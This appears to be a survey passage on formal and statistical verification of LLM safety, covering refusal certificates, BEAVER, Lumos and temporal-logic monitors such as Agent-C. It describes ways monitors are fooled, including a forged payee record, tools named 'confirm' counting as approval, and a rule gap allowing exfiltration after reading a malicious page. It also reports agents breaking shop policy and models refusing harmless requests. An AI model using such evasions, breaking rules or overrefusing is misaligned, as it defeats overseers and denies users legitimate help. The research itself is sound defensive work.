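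The defence reduced the average success rate of nine attacks on Gemma-2-9B from 19.5% to zero. But when attackers tuned their prompts against the defended model, they succeeded 53% of the time, compared with 70% without the defence, and the figure varied widely between runs. This is consistent with the theorem, because harmful replies may lie on the safe side of the learned boundary, or the activations may not change as assumed. Tran and colleagues state that their guarantees depend on the learned boundary being correct and do not extend to the generated text. For Qwen2-1.5B, stronger steering cut the success rate of tuned attacks from 25% to 3%, but the share of harmless prompts that the model refused rose from 29% to 77%, and its score on the knowledge test fell from 56% to 38%.

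Both groups look at the current activations. In *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability* (2025), the unsafe region also includes every earlier state that leads to a harmful reply, much as an aircraft is already in trouble some seconds before a collision. Somebody still has to supply the set of harmful responses that defines this region.

In *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation*, Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026) give the strictest guarantee so far. They prove that a toxicity score stays below its limit by a fixed margin throughout generation, as long as the model's state remains in a region where their steering works. The proof assumes an idealised model in which layers form a continuous flow and no tokens are sampled. They say it covers only this model and this score, not the behaviour of a deployed chatbot. In their simulation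 of a network with two tokens, each a point on a circle, no run crossed the limit, but 1.3% broke the margin, possibly because a computer has to approximate the continuous flow in steps.

### What would tie the region to harm

Control engineers have stated the condition that a safe region of activations has to meet. Let U be the set of unsafe situations in the real world and E the encoder. In *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees* (2025), the safe region is

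{ z : no x in U has E(x) = z }.

The safe region excludes every point to which the encoder could map a situation in U, the set of unsafe situations, so any situation mapped into the region is safe. For a robot, an engineer can define U, perhaps as all positions less than half a metre from a wall. For a chatbot, U is the set of harmful texts, and the region was supposed to make defining that set unnecessary.

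Without U, the link between region and harm rests on labelled examples, though accuracy on those examples can be very high. In *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification*, Uehara, Imai and colleagues (2026) trained a second network to re-express the activations of Qwen3.5-9B as sparse features, of which only a few are active at a time. Two planes were then enough for 12 of 14 types of harm, with accuracies of about 95% to 99%. A single polytope for all types missed 5.2% of the harmful texts and wrongly flagged 6.8% of the safe ones. Cone-shaped regions did slightly better.

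Those test texts came from the same English-language collection as the training texts, and nobody had written them to fool the classifier. An attacker needs only one harmful text that the encoder places on the safe side, and can keep trying until they find one.

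## Can refusal be specified as a probability over prompts and responses?

Nobody has managed to define harmful requests as a region of token, embedding or activation space. It is much easier to write a program that generates them, for example by picking a request from a published list and rewording it. Such a program defines a probability distribution, and a specification can refer to that distribution without describing everything in it. However, the guarantee then holds only for a percentage of inputs rather than for every input.

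Let D be a distribution over harmful requests and M the language model. Let Φ be an *oracle*, a fixed, deterministic test that decides whether a complete response is a refusal. A *probabilistic specification* of refusal then reads:

Pr[Φ(y) = refusal] ≥ 0.99, where x comes from D and y is M's response to x.

The overall probability of refusal averages over both the requests drawn from D and the model's random responses to them. A model that refuses every request 99% of the time therefore gets the same score as one that always refuses 99% of requests and always answers the rest. A specification can treat the two sources of randomness separately, for example by requiring that 99% of requests from D each have a refusal probability of at least 0.9.

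A model that refuses everything satisfies both versions perfectly. The developer therefore needs a second specification, with a distribution D′ of harmless requests:

Pr[Φ(y) = refusal] ≤ 0.02, where x comes from D′ and y is M's response to x.

D′ has to include requests that resemble harmful ones, such as a nurse's question about overdoses. If it contained only requests for pancake recipes, a model that refused every prompt containing the word "poison" could pass both tests.

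### An early certificate that kept "for every"

In 2023, attackers could get chatbots to answer harmful requests by adding a string of gibberish. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) proposed a defence called erase-and-check. It runs a safety filter on the prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, without its last two, and so on up to 20. If the filter flags any of these versions, the procedure labels the prompt harmful.

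If the filter flags a request P with nothing appended, an attacker cannot get P past the procedure by appending up to 20 tokens, because one of the shortened versions it checks is P itself. Certifying P against every such ending therefore takes a single run of the filter, on P. With Llama 2 as the filter, 92% of the harmful prompts in the test collection got this certificate. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so each certificate covers about 10^90 endings of 20 tokens.

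This is a worst-case guarantee over an exactly defined input set, but the set contains no rephrasings of P. If the added tokens can appear anywhere in the prompt, the number of versions to check grows exponentially with the number of added tokens. The guarantee covers only how the filter handles harmful prompts, not what the chatbot replies. Kumar and colleagues only tested the procedure on harmless prompts, and it let 97% of them through.

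### What 300 draws can prove

Someone who wants to check the first specification can draw 300 requests independently from D and run the model on each. Suppose the oracle finds 300 refusals. The failure rate p could still be above zero, and the Clopper-Pearson method, published in 1934, works out how far above. If the rate is p, the chance of seeing no failure in 300 draws is (1 − p)^300. The method finds the p at which this chance has dropped to 2.5%:

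(1 − p)^300 = 0.025, so p = 1 − 0.025^(1/300) ≈ 0.0122.

The certificate bounds the model's failure rate at 1.2% of the requests, with 95% confidence. The remaining 5% is split evenly between the upper bound and a lower bound, which here is zero. A developer who needs only the upper bound can assign the whole 5% to it, which reduces the bound to 0.99%, so 300 draws without a failure are just enough to certify a refusal rate of at least 99%.

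With x failures in n draws, the upper bound is the p that solves

Σ C(n, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ = 0.025, summing over k = 0 to x,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k draws out of n. The lower bound solves the same equation with the sum running from x to n. A single failure in 300 raises the upper bound to about 1.8%. If the model refuses 6 of 300 harmless requests, its rate of needless refusals lies between 0.7% and 4.3%, and the developer can't yet certify the 2% limit in the second specification.

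These formulas don't depend on the number of requests in D or the size of the model. The method therefore works for the largest models, including those that outsiders can reach only through a company's interface, which is why it has spread while proofs are still limited to small classifiers. But certifying a failure rate below one in a million takes about 3 million draws without a failure, even if only the upper bound is needed.

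The 95% describes the procedure, so someone who issues many such certificates should expect up to one in twenty to be false, whereas a sound verifier never proves a false property. The draws must also be independent and come from the same distribution, which is easy to get wrong. A judge model that retains earlier conversations, for instance, would break the guarantee.

### Distributions built from graphs

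In *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?*, Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) applied this to conversations of several turns, in which an attacker may approach a harmful goal through innocent-looking questions. They did not seek a yes-or-no guarantee because they expect every model to give a catastrophic answer somewhere in a large enough space of conversations, and a specification that every model fails can't be used to choose between models.

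They took 68 harmful goals from a public benchmark, covering cybercrime and chemical or biological weapons, and had language models write 100 related but milder questions for each. The questions for each goal form the nodes of a graph, and an edge joins two questions if their embeddings are similar but not almost identical. A random conversation can then follow a path through the graph, so that each question relates to the one before. In an adaptive version, the next question tends to be closer to the goal if the model answered the last one and further away if it refused. Another version ignores the edges when drawing questions and sometimes adds a jailbreak prompt.

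For each goal and distribution, Wang and colleagues drew 50 conversations and asked GPT-4o whether any reply revealed what the attacker wanted. On the cybercrime goals, DeepSeek-R1's failure rate was between 72% and 94% with the distribution that included jailbreak prompts. On the chemical and biological goals, Claude Sonnet 4's was between 0.1% and 10.6% whichever distribution they used. These figures are medians over the goals, not confidence intervals. Fifty conversations can show that a model is dangerous but are too few to show that it is safe, because even 50 refusals leave an upper bound of 7.1% on the failure rate, which is high when the failure is helping with a chemical weapon.

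Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Lumos*, turned this kind of certificate into a programming language. A Lumos program describes how to draw one random case from a graph and what counts as success, and the language takes care of the repetition and the statistics. Their version of the multi-turn specification looks like this in simplified notation, with three turns and 300 draws:

```
estimateProb 0.05 300 "Clopper-Pearson":
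    v1 := sample(all questions)
    v2 := sample(neighbours of v1)
    v3 := sample(neighbours of v2, without v1)
    r1 := model(v1)
    r2 := model(v1, r1, v2)
    r3 := model(v1, r1, v2, r2, v3)
    toEstimate(safe(r1) and safe(r2) and safe(r3))
```

The first line sets the error probability, the number of draws and the statistical method. The programmer can give some questions more weight than others. `safe` is an external judge. The adaptive version changes only a few lines, to make the choice of v2 depend on r1. Chaudhary and colleagues also rewrote two older certificates in Lumos. One is a hyperproperty because it compares a model's responses to prompts that differ only in a person's gender. The other draws exam questions from a medical graph with over 100,000 nodes.

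People can therefore read and dispute the specification, which they can't do with an embedding rectangle. For example, a policy specialist could look at the program above and object that real attackers don't stop after three questions.

Their new driving specifications show why such objections matter. A simulator draws road scenes, a model that accepts images answers a question about each, and the program compares the answer with the known truth. In clear weather, Qwen2-VL correctly said that a right turn was possible between 78% and 88% of the time. In hard rain, this fell to between 3% and 10%, which the abstract describes as unsafe responses with a probability of at least 90%. But the road was clear in every scene, so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%, and Qwen2-VL's error was too much caution. In one published failure, it said that a right turn was "not advisable"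 because of poor visibility, which is hard to call unsafe.

The braking specification is better designed because it mixes scenes with and without a barrier, so a model can't pass by always giving the same answer. Another model, Llava, scored between 19% and 30% on it in clear weather, worse than random guessing. In one case, Llava labelled the road clear when a barrier was right in front of the car.

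### Bounding all the responses to one prompt

All of these certificates use one response per prompt or conversation. If a model refuses nine times out of ten, one response to a prompt may well not reveal that it sometimes fails to refuse, but an attacker can ask again. For one prompt, *BEAVER* calculates a lower and an upper bound on the probability that the response satisfies the oracle, and these bounds involve no confidence level.

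The method stores what it has explored in a *token trie*, a tree that starts from the empty response and branches at every token. The probability of a node is the product of the probabilities along the path to it. The tips of the tree form the *frontier*, which has three parts: complete responses that the oracle accepts, complete responses that it rejects, and nodes that are still unresolved. At any moment,

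lower bound = total probability of the accepted responses,
upper bound = 1 − total probability of the rejected responses.

The gap between the two is the total probability of the unresolved nodes. At each step, BEAVER picks the most probable unresolved node. If the node is a complete response, the oracle classifies it. Otherwise, a forward pass (one run of the model) gives the probabilities of all possible next tokens.

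In this example, a model with a very small vocabulary receives a harmful request. "[steps]" stands for harmful instructions, and ■ marks the end of a response. The oracle accepts refusals.

| Node picked | Probability | What happens | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 1.00 | Branches: Sorry 0.50, I 0.30, Sure 0.20 | 0 | 1 |
| Sorry | 0.50 | Branches: ■ 0.45, but 0.05 | 0 | 1 |
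| Sorry ■ | 0.45 | Oracle accepts | 0.45 | 1 |
| I | 0.30 | Branches: cannot 0.24, can 0.06 | 0.45 | 1 |
| I cannot | 0.24 | Branches: ■ 0.18, but 0.06 | 0.45 | 1 |
| Sure | 0.20 | Branches: [steps] 0.16, ■ 0.04 | 0.45 | 1 |
| I cannot ■ | 0.18 | Oracle accepts | 0.63 | 1 |
| Sure [steps] | 0.16 | Branches: ■ 0.12, [steps] 0.04 | 0.63 | 1 |
| Sure [steps] ■ | 0.12 | Oracle rejects | 0.63 | 0.88 |

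Six forward passes establish that the model refuses with a probability between 0.63 and 0.88. The five unresolved nodes have a total probability of 0.25. If the specification requires a refusal probability of at least 0.9, the model violates it whatever those nodes lead to, because the upper bound is below 0.9.

BEAVER labels a prompt *risky* when the upper bound falls below the required probability, *safe* when the lower bound reaches it, and *open* otherwise. It stops when no unresolved node has a probability above a chosen tolerance, such as 0.08 in the example. A node is never more probable than its parent, so any method of this kind has to expand every incomplete node above the tolerance. BEAVER expands only those nodes, so no such method can reach the tolerance with fewer forward passes.

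Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, search the same kind of tree for harmful responses only. They guide the search with a direction in the model's activations that they associate with harm. This is safer than using activations as the specification, because a badly chosen direction only slows the search, and the probabilities of the harmful responses it finds still add up to a valid lower bound on the probability of harm. The method gives no upper bound, so it can prove that a prompt is risky but not that it is safe.

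### What BEAVER found

*BEAVER* tested five open-weight models, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, on three tasks of 300 prompts each. Every prompt came with an adversarial instruction, and the required probability was 0.9.

- *Privacy.* The prompt lists five people from the emails of the bankrupt company Enron with their addresses and asks for a sixth address. A response violates the oracle if it contains any of 3,294 Enron addresses.
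- *Secure code.* The model continues a C or C++ program from just before an insecure line. A set of pattern-matching rules looks for known weaknesses.
- *Toxicity.* The model continues a provocative sentence. A classifier named Detoxify must score every stage of the response below 0.5.

Verifying one prompt took about two minutes for code and for toxicity. On toxicity, BEAVER labelled 969 of the 1,500 model-prompt pairs as risky, 7.6 times as many as a sampling-based verifier, with less than a quarter as many forward passes. On code, it found 1.2 times as many risky pairs as the sampling-based verifier, and on privacy the two methods agreed almost completely.

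The 7.6 needs some care, because the sampling verifier does not use Clopper-Pearson. It adds up the exact probabilities of the distinct responses it draws, so it also has to reach certainty, and it gains nothing from drawing the same response twice. Its budget for a toxicity prompt allowed at least 78 complete responses. Gemma-3-12B's responses were toxic at least 68% of the time on average, and an ordinary Clopper-Pearson interval from 78 responses would have identified most of its risky prompts with 95% confidence. BEAVER is much better than sampling at reaching certainty, but the comparison doesn't show that it finds risky prompts that ordinary sampling would miss, since "risky" here means a violation rate above 10%, which is not rare.

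The team then combined both levels. The 300 prompts were independent draws from a larger distribution, so a Clopper-Pearson interval around the number of risky ones bounds the share of risky prompts in the whole distribution:

| Model | Privacy | Secure code | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 45–57% | 29–40% | 14–23% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 43–54% | 33–45% | 90–96% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48–60% | 34–46% | 83–91% |
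| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 47–58% | 27–38% | 26–37% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 45–56% | 46–57% | 90–96% |

With 95% confidence, at least 42% of the adversarial contexts for the privacy task are risky for each of the five models. The corresponding minimum in the results is 27% for code and 14% for toxicity, although the introduction of *BEAVER* applies the 42% figure to all three tasks. The upper ends of the intervals limit only the share of prompts that BEAVER can prove risky, and some of the prompts it leaves undecided may be risky too.

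Chaudhary and colleagues had already called an earlier version of BEAVER from a Lumos program. Across ten privacy specifications, they certified that Qwen-3 (4B) reveals an address with an average probability of at least 24%. When they drew one response per prompt with the model's default settings, the probability of revealing the address was only between 1% and 6%. They attributed the difference to those settings, which make unlikely tokens even less likely, whereas BEAVER uses the raw probabilities. The settings may not explain the whole difference, because *BEAVER* later reported that changing them altered at most 6 of 300 privacy verdicts.

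The settings matter more for Qwen3-4B on the code task. With the raw probabilities, 144 of 300 prompts were undecided and 53 were found to be safe. With settings that favour likely tokens, only 9 were undecided and 189 were found to be safe, while the number of risky prompts barely changed. A specification of this type should therefore name the settings that the developer will use.

### Refusals are harder to certify than violations

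All three tasks involve checking whether a response contains something forbidden. Once a forbidden address or insult has appeared, later text cannot remove it, so a verifier can reject the whole branch of the tree at that point. A refusal cannot be identified early in the same way, because "I cannot help with that" may continue with "but here is how others do it", so the oracle can only judge the complete response.

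By then the response may have split into too many versions. Suppose a polite refusal contains ten places where the model chooses between two equally likely phrasings. There are then 1,024 possible refusals, each with a probability of just under 0.001. BEAVER used a tolerance of 0.001 for its longer responses, so it would leave all of them unresolved, and the lower bound would stay at zero even for a model that always refuses.

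This problem arose when the team used BEAVER to verify the answers of reasoning models that had already decided to refuse a toxic prompt. For one model, BEAVER could certify only 1 of 301 such answers as safe. A lower tolerance helps, but each tenfold reduction requires five to seven times as many forward passes. Responses were also limited to 16 tokens for the privacy task and 32 for the others, and the team names longer responses as the next step. For a chatbot's usual reply of several hundred tokens, sampling remains the practical way to certify refusals.

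### What the oracle misses

Every certificate here bounds only the rate of failures that the oracle detects. If an oracle misses half of the harmful replies at random, 300 draws without a detected failure bound the true failure rate at 2.4% instead of 1.2%. If it misses every reply of a certain kind, the certificate gives no bound on that kind, and a judge model may well share such blind spots with the model under test. False alarms can also make a specification impossible to meet, as when an oracle mistakes 3% of refusals for harmful answers and the required rate is 99%.

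An oracle can also measure something slightly different from what its name suggests. The privacy oracle checks only the response, so it cannot distinguish an address the model memorised from one it guessed from the pattern of the five examples. Toxicity results also depend on the threshold. In an earlier experiment with 318 prompts, raising Detoxify's threshold from 0.4 to 0.8 reduced the number of risky prompts for Llama-3.1-8B from 243 to 201.

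*BEAVER* replies that benchmarks and red-teaming rely on the same oracles, so an unreliable oracle undermines them equally. It says a looser detector "defines a weaker property, not a weaker certificate". Chaudhary and colleagues likewise treat better judges as a separate problem and let users swap in new ones. The comparison with benchmarks is fair, and every verifier takes the property it checks as given. But people will read "certified safe" as a claim about harm. For refusal, the oracle determines most of what the specification means, so treating it as a separate problem leaves the harder half of the specification unsolved.

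### Attackers do not draw at random

The measured failure rate depends on the distribution of prompts as much as on the oracle. On chemical and biological goals, the median interval for DeepSeek-R1 was 55% to 82% when Wang and colleagues drew random questions with occasional jailbreaks, and 22% to 50% when the conversation followed a path through the graph. Each interval applies only to the distribution it was measured on. BEAVER's privacy distribution contains 10,000 prompts, all built from 50 requests, one cover story about restoring damaged records, and 20 optional extra sentences. Its result of "at least 42% of adversarial contexts" therefore covers only variations on that story.

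A low failure rate over a distribution gives little assurance against someone who searches for failures. Suppose only one prompt out of 10,000 produces a harmful answer, and it always does. A random sample of 300 prompts will miss it 97% of the time and give a correct upper bound of 1.2% on the failure rate. But anyone who finds that prompt can post it online, and then it works for everyone. Even an unsophisticated attacker can succeed by trying repeatedly. At a failure rate of 1.2%, the probability that at least one of a hundred independent attempts succeeds is about 70%.

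Wang and colleagues answer that the distribution can include the attacker's behaviour. Their adaptive version reacts to refusals, and they would allow a second language model to invent new attacks, as long as the whole process defines a fixed distribution. This makes the test harder to pass and the certificate more informative. However, the certificate still covers only the strategies written into the program, and a real attacker may have read the program and chosen a different strategy.

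*Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) returns to the worst case, sorting the conversation into "modes" and looking for the worst path between them. This gives a better bound than multiplying a guaranteed safety probability over the turns, which would reduce 0.99 per turn to 0.90 after ten. But the modes come from the structure of embedding space, so the embedding gap applies here too, and someone has to show that the modes cover what an attacker might write.

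## What can temporal logic say about an agent's conduct?

Instead of sampling conversations, we can have a program check each of an agent's actions against a rule just before the agent carries it out, whatever conversation led to it. Many of the rules worth checking concern the order of events. For example, a rule may allow a payment only after a confirmation, so the payment alone isn't enough to determine whether the agent is breaking the rule.

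### Formulas about order

Linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli applied to computer programs in 1977, is a notation for such rules. A formula in this logic is true or false of a trace. At each step of the trace some *atomic propositions* hold and the others do not. For a shopping agent, `pay` could hold at every step where the log shows a payment, and `confirm` wherever it shows that the user confirmed. Formulas combine these with "not" (¬), "or" (∨), "if … then" (→) and operators that refer to other steps:

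| Formula | Name | Holds at a step if |
|---|---|---|
| X p | next | p holds at the next step |
| G p | always | p holds now and at every later step |
| F p | eventually | p holds now or at some later step |
| p U q | until | q holds now or later, and p holds at every step before that |
| Y p | yesterday | p held one step ago |
| O p | once | p holds now or held at some earlier step |
| p S q | since | q holds now or held earlier, and p has held at every step after that |

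"The agent makes no payment before the user confirms" then becomes

(¬pay U confirm) ∨ G ¬pay.

The part after ∨ is there because "until" requires the confirmation to arrive at some point, and an agent that never pays has not broken the rule. A past-time operator makes the same rule shorter:

G (pay → O confirm).

Consider a trace in which the agent pays twice.

| Step | Event | O confirm | pay → O confirm | ¬pay S confirm | pay → Y (¬pay S confirm) |
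|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent searches for shoes | no | holds | no | holds |
| 2 | Agent offers a pair for $40 | no | holds | no | holds |
| 3 | User confirms | yes | holds | yes | holds |
| 4 | Agent pays $40 | yes | holds | no | holds |
| 5 | Agent pays $40 again | yes | holds | no | fails |

At steps 1 to 3 there is no payment, so both "if pay" conditions hold automatically. At step 4 the agent pays, and O confirm is true because of step 3. O confirm is still true at step 5, so the short rule allows the second payment and any later ones. The last column shows a stricter rule, G (pay → Y (¬pay S confirm)), under which each payment needs a new confirmation. Its condition holds at step 4 because ¬pay S confirm was true at step 3. It fails at step 5 because the payment at step 4 made ¬pay S confirm false.

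Pnueli's logic describes infinite runs, but an agent's session ends, so researchers use a finite-trace version, as *Toward Safe LLM Agents* does in its definition of a safe plan. In this version, "eventually p" is false if the trace ends before p happens. While the agent is still running, it may be too early to tell whether such a formula is true. A condition about the past has a definite value at every step, which makes it convenient for a *monitor*, a program that checks the trace as it grows.

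The monitor can turn the formula into an automaton, a machine with a few states, so that it doesn't have to reread the trace each time. The stricter payment rule needs three states: "no payment authorised", "one payment authorised" and "violated". A confirmation moves the machine from the first state to the second, and a payment moves it back. A payment in the first state moves it to "violated". *LogicGuard* (2025) uses automata to supervise agents that do household tasks or look for diamonds in Minecraft.

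Even a short formula can misstate the rule it is meant to express. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) lists four rules that a guard with no memory of earlier calls cannot enforce: a refund only after a policy check, no changes to a file after a money-laundering check, at most two transfers, and, once the agent has read untrusted content, a new confirmation before it sends anything. The printed formula for the last rule is (¬send U confirm) ∨ G ¬send, which doesn't mention reading. An agent could get its confirmation, read a malicious web page, then send the user's data, and the formula would still hold. The English rule corresponds to G (read → ((¬send U confirm) ∨ G ¬send)).

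### Margins, data and deadlines

*Signal temporal logic* replaces yes-or-no propositions with inequalities over quantities that change over time, and gives a numerical margin as well as a verdict. Wang and Wei (2025), in *ProbGuard*, use it for traffic laws, such as one that requires a car to exceed 0.5 metres per second within ten seconds once the light is green and the way is clear. A car that reaches 1.4 in that time satisfies the rule with a margin of 0.9, while one that reaches only 0.3 violates it with a margin of −0.2. Margins are useful for controllers built from neural networks, because a shrinking margin can give warning before anything goes wrong. Wang and Wei tested their monitor on Apollo, a driving system that mixes neural networks with hand-written code. They point out that margins in different units are hard to compare, since 0.4 means something different for a speed than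 for a distance. Yes-or-no propositions such as "the user confirmed" have no natural margin at all.

*Metric first-order temporal logic* adds data and time limits, which are more useful for a shopping agent. Its propositions take arguments, and its operators take time windows:

for every payee p and amount a, G (pay(p, a) → O[0, 10 min] confirm(p, a)).

A temporal logic that handles data values and time limits can require a user's confirmation to match the payment amount and be recent, so that confirming 40 dollars doesn't cover a payment of 400, and yesterday's confirmation doesn't cover today's payment. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) gives a rule that lets an agent export data only if the user consented within the last 24 hours. MonPoly, an existing monitor for this logic, allowed an export 12 hours after consent and flagged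 an identical one after 48 hours.

### A formula for deception

"The agent never deceives the user" is easier to write than any of the payment rules:

G ¬deceive.

More elaborate versions are no harder to write. For example, G (deceive → F correct) requires the agent to eventually correct every deception. The operators have exact definitions, and a two-state automaton could check the first formula if someone supplied the truth value of `deceive` at each step.

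Nobody can supply those truth values. Suppose the agent writes "only two pairs left at this price". The same words in the log may be true on Monday and false on Tuesday. Even when the sentence is false, the agent may have copied an outdated page in good faith. A true sentence can also mislead, for instance if the price is about to drop. Temporal operators cannot settle such cases, because they only combine truth values determined elsewhere.

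Existing systems mostly use propositions that a few lines of code can evaluate. *Specification-based Security Evaluation of Real-World Agents Tool-Calling …* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) allows propositions that compare a field with a value, search a text for a string, or check whether a record has a certain field. Its software evaluates the propositions first and passes only their truth values to the formula checker. *MENTOR* (2026) ties each proposition to one tool and a yes-or-no test. It also links each rule to its source sentence in a written manual, so that the agent can be shown that sentence when it breaks the rule.

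The log may not contain enough information to evaluate even such simple propositions. In an example from Fu and colleagues, an agent runs a script named audit.py while editing a document. The script secretly creates a forbidden directory, and a later step deletes it. Neither the log nor the computer's final state shows anything wrong. Their system catches the violation because it checks for the directory after every step.

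In a chat there are often no tool calls to test, so the propositions have to come from the messages. TemporalGuard, from Cohen and colleagues' *Temporal guardrails for LLM conversations* (2026), maps messages to propositions and, according to *CaMeLoT* (2026), uses past-time logic to enforce rules on the conversation so far. *SpecGuard* (2026) looks for jailbreaks in a similar way. Its automata need at most three states to detect a suspicious pattern across two neighbouring turns. They can be this small because the system does the difficult work of deciding what each message is doing before they run. It cannot revise these labels, so an innocent-looking question keeps its original label even if later messages make its purpose clear.

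The usual labeller is a language model. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (2026) supports this division of labour, having found language models very effective at labelling single propositions but limited at reasoning about order over time. Its tests of temporal reasoning use propositions such as whether an owl appears at some step, which is much easier to recognise than deception. A model that labels `deceive` is a judge model, and may well share the errors of the agent it judges.

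### Blocking a call before it happens

For tool calls, temporal rules can do more than raise an alarm. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, built Agent-C, which prevents a model from making a call that breaks a rule. One of its rules, in simplified notation, reads:

```
before get_order_details(order):
    require an earlier call f = find_user_id_by_email(email)
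    where output(f) is not an error
    and state(owner of order) = output(f)
```

Before the agent looks up any order, it must have successfully looked up a user by email, and the order must belong to that user. `output` refers to the result of an earlier call and `state` to the shop's records. The language also has `After`, `Seq` (one call followed by another), `Forall` and `Exists`.

Agent-C applies the rules while the model is writing:

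1. The model generates the name of a tool and then its arguments, and Agent-C checks that each argument has the right type.
2. Agent-C looks up any records that the rules mention.
3. It adds the proposed call to the trace and translates the trace and the rules into one formula of first-order logic.
4. A solver looks for a way to continue the trace that satisfies every rule. SAT means that one exists, so the call may go ahead. (In network verification, SAT is the bad answer.)
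5. If the solver finds none, Agent-C deletes the call back to the tool's name and has the model try again. With commercial models, whose token probabilities outsiders cannot fully see, it has to prompt for the whole call again.

Kamath and colleagues prove that if the trace complied with the rules before a call, it still complies afterwards. The proof does not depend on the language model's internals, so the model can be any size. It also covers every possible conversation, including attacks nobody has thought of, so there is no need to describe the set of harmful prompts. The guarantee assumes that no other process changes the shop's records in the meantime.

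A gate of this kind can stop an action but cannot make the model perform one. If a rule requires the agent to close every file it opens and one is still open, Agent-C can only end the session with an error. *CaMeLoT* instead extracts temporal requirements from the user's request and verifies the agent's whole plan against them before anything runs, so a plan that omits a required step fails immediately.

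Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, 115 for a shop and 50 for an airline. *Conformance* is the share of tasks in which the agent broke no rule, and *utility* is the share in which it also completed the task. With Agent-C, conformance was 100% in every row of the results table.

| Model | Tasks | Conformance without Agent-C | Utility without | Utility with |
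|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Shop | 37.7% | 25.5% | 53.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | Airline | 35.3% | 17.3% | 35.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Shop | 93.0% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Airline | 70.0% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5 | Shop | 91.9% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5 | Airline | 71.3% | 38.0% | 42.8% |

They also wrote 17 shop tasks in which the user tries to get the agent to break the rules. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the harmful action in 29% of these without Agent-C and in none with it. Agent-C mostly beat AgentSpec, an earlier rule-based monitor. However, AgentSpec had slightly higher utility (38.7%) on the airline tasks with Qwen3-32B, where it followed the rules 79% of the time. The average task took 44% longer with Agent-C than without a guard.

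The theorem predicts the 100%, so the utility column is more informative. Part of the gain comes from how utility is defined, because an unguarded agent gets no credit for a task it completes by breaking a rule. But when Agent-C stops an agent, the agent evidently often finds a permitted way to do the task.

The propositions need closer scrutiny than the score because the agent can make one true by mistake. τ-bench has no log entry for "the user agreed", so Kamath and colleagues added a tool named `action_confirmed`, which only records the user's approval in the trace. The agent calls this tool itself. If it misreads "yes, that one looks nice" as consent, it can record an approval the user never gave, and the payment that follows will still satisfy the rule.

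Another rule also has a gap. The shop's policy allows refunds only to the original payment method or to an existing gift card. Agent-C correctly blocked a customer's attempt to divert a refund to PayPal, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 had tried to carry out when running without Agent-C. But the printed formula, which Kamath and colleagues describe as a faithful translation of the policy, accepts any payment method whose identifier contains the text "gift_card". It doesn't require the card to exist or to belong to the customer.

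Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote another set of rules from the policy document. Although this set contained some unnecessary checks, it matched the hand-written rules' 100% conformance and 42.1% utility on the shop tasks, with the small model Qwen3-8B as the agent. This result is encouraging, but it covers one policy in one domain, and *Toward Safe LLM Agents* reports much poorer results for a related translation task.

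### What the recorded attacks leave out

Kekatos and colleagues wanted to know how well general rules work on attacks the rules were not designed for. They took runs that other researchers had recorded and replayed them through MonPoly, without running any agent. Some runs came from AgentDojo, in which someone has planted instructions in an email or other text that the agent reads. Others came from STAC, which contains 483 attacks made up of tool calls that look harmless individually. All five rules require approval before a risky action. The risky actions are deleting things, switching off protections, moving money, sending data out and changing settings.

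The rules flagged 71.8% of the STAC attacks and 70.1% of the successful AgentDojo attacks on GPT-4o. They also flagged 29.3% of harmless runs, which is far too many for a system that blocks every flagged action.

The monitoring itself worked. Four different monitors, one of them with a machine-checked proof of correctness, flagged exactly the same 347 STAC attacks. But the traces contain almost no approvals. In AgentDojo the user sends only one message, at the start, and so cannot approve anything later. The rule "no risky action without approval" then amounts to "no risky action", which a list of keywords could enforce equally well. On the banking tasks, where both the assigned tasks and the attacks involve moving money, the rules flagged 97.4% of successful attacks and 79.2% of harmless runs. Approvals are more common in τ-bench. In 52.5% of 1,980 recorded conversations, the user gives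 permission before the agent changes anything.

Even when an approval appears, the agent may have supplied it itself, as with `action_confirmed`. In one STAC attack, the agent calls `search_db`, `read`, `confirm_for_deletion` and `delete`. The software counts any tool with "confirm" in its name as an approval, so the call to `confirm_for_deletion` satisfies the rule and the software doesn't flag the attack.

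Rules that use data did better. In one banking attack, the agent reads an email with an instruction to "pay the March difference" to an account that appears nowhere else. A legitimate run has the same three calls (read the inbox, look up past transactions, send money), but the payment goes to a supplier the user has paid before. Compared with the general rule on payments, a rule that flags only payments to unknown payees reduced false alarms from 44% to 24% of harmless banking runs, but detection also fell, from 79.2% to 70.0%.

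An attacker can exploit this rule because the monitor identifies known payees from text that the attacker can write. Kekatos and colleagues planted one line, formatted as an account record, that named the attacker's account. The monitor then accepted 94% of the payments it had previously flagged. They changed the definition of "known" to include a payee only if a lookup made by the agent itself had returned the name. After this change the attack never worked, and the rates of detection and false alarms stayed the same. An attacker who controls the lookup tool could still get payments past the monitor.

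In a third collection, R-Judge, most of the harm comes from what a text means, as with misinformation, unsafe advice and breaches of privacy. The rules flagged 23.6% of its unsafe records and 16.3% of its safe ones. Kekatos and colleagues treat judging the meaning of free text as beyond this kind of monitoring. `deceive` is beyond it for the same reason.

### Does the agent still finish the job?

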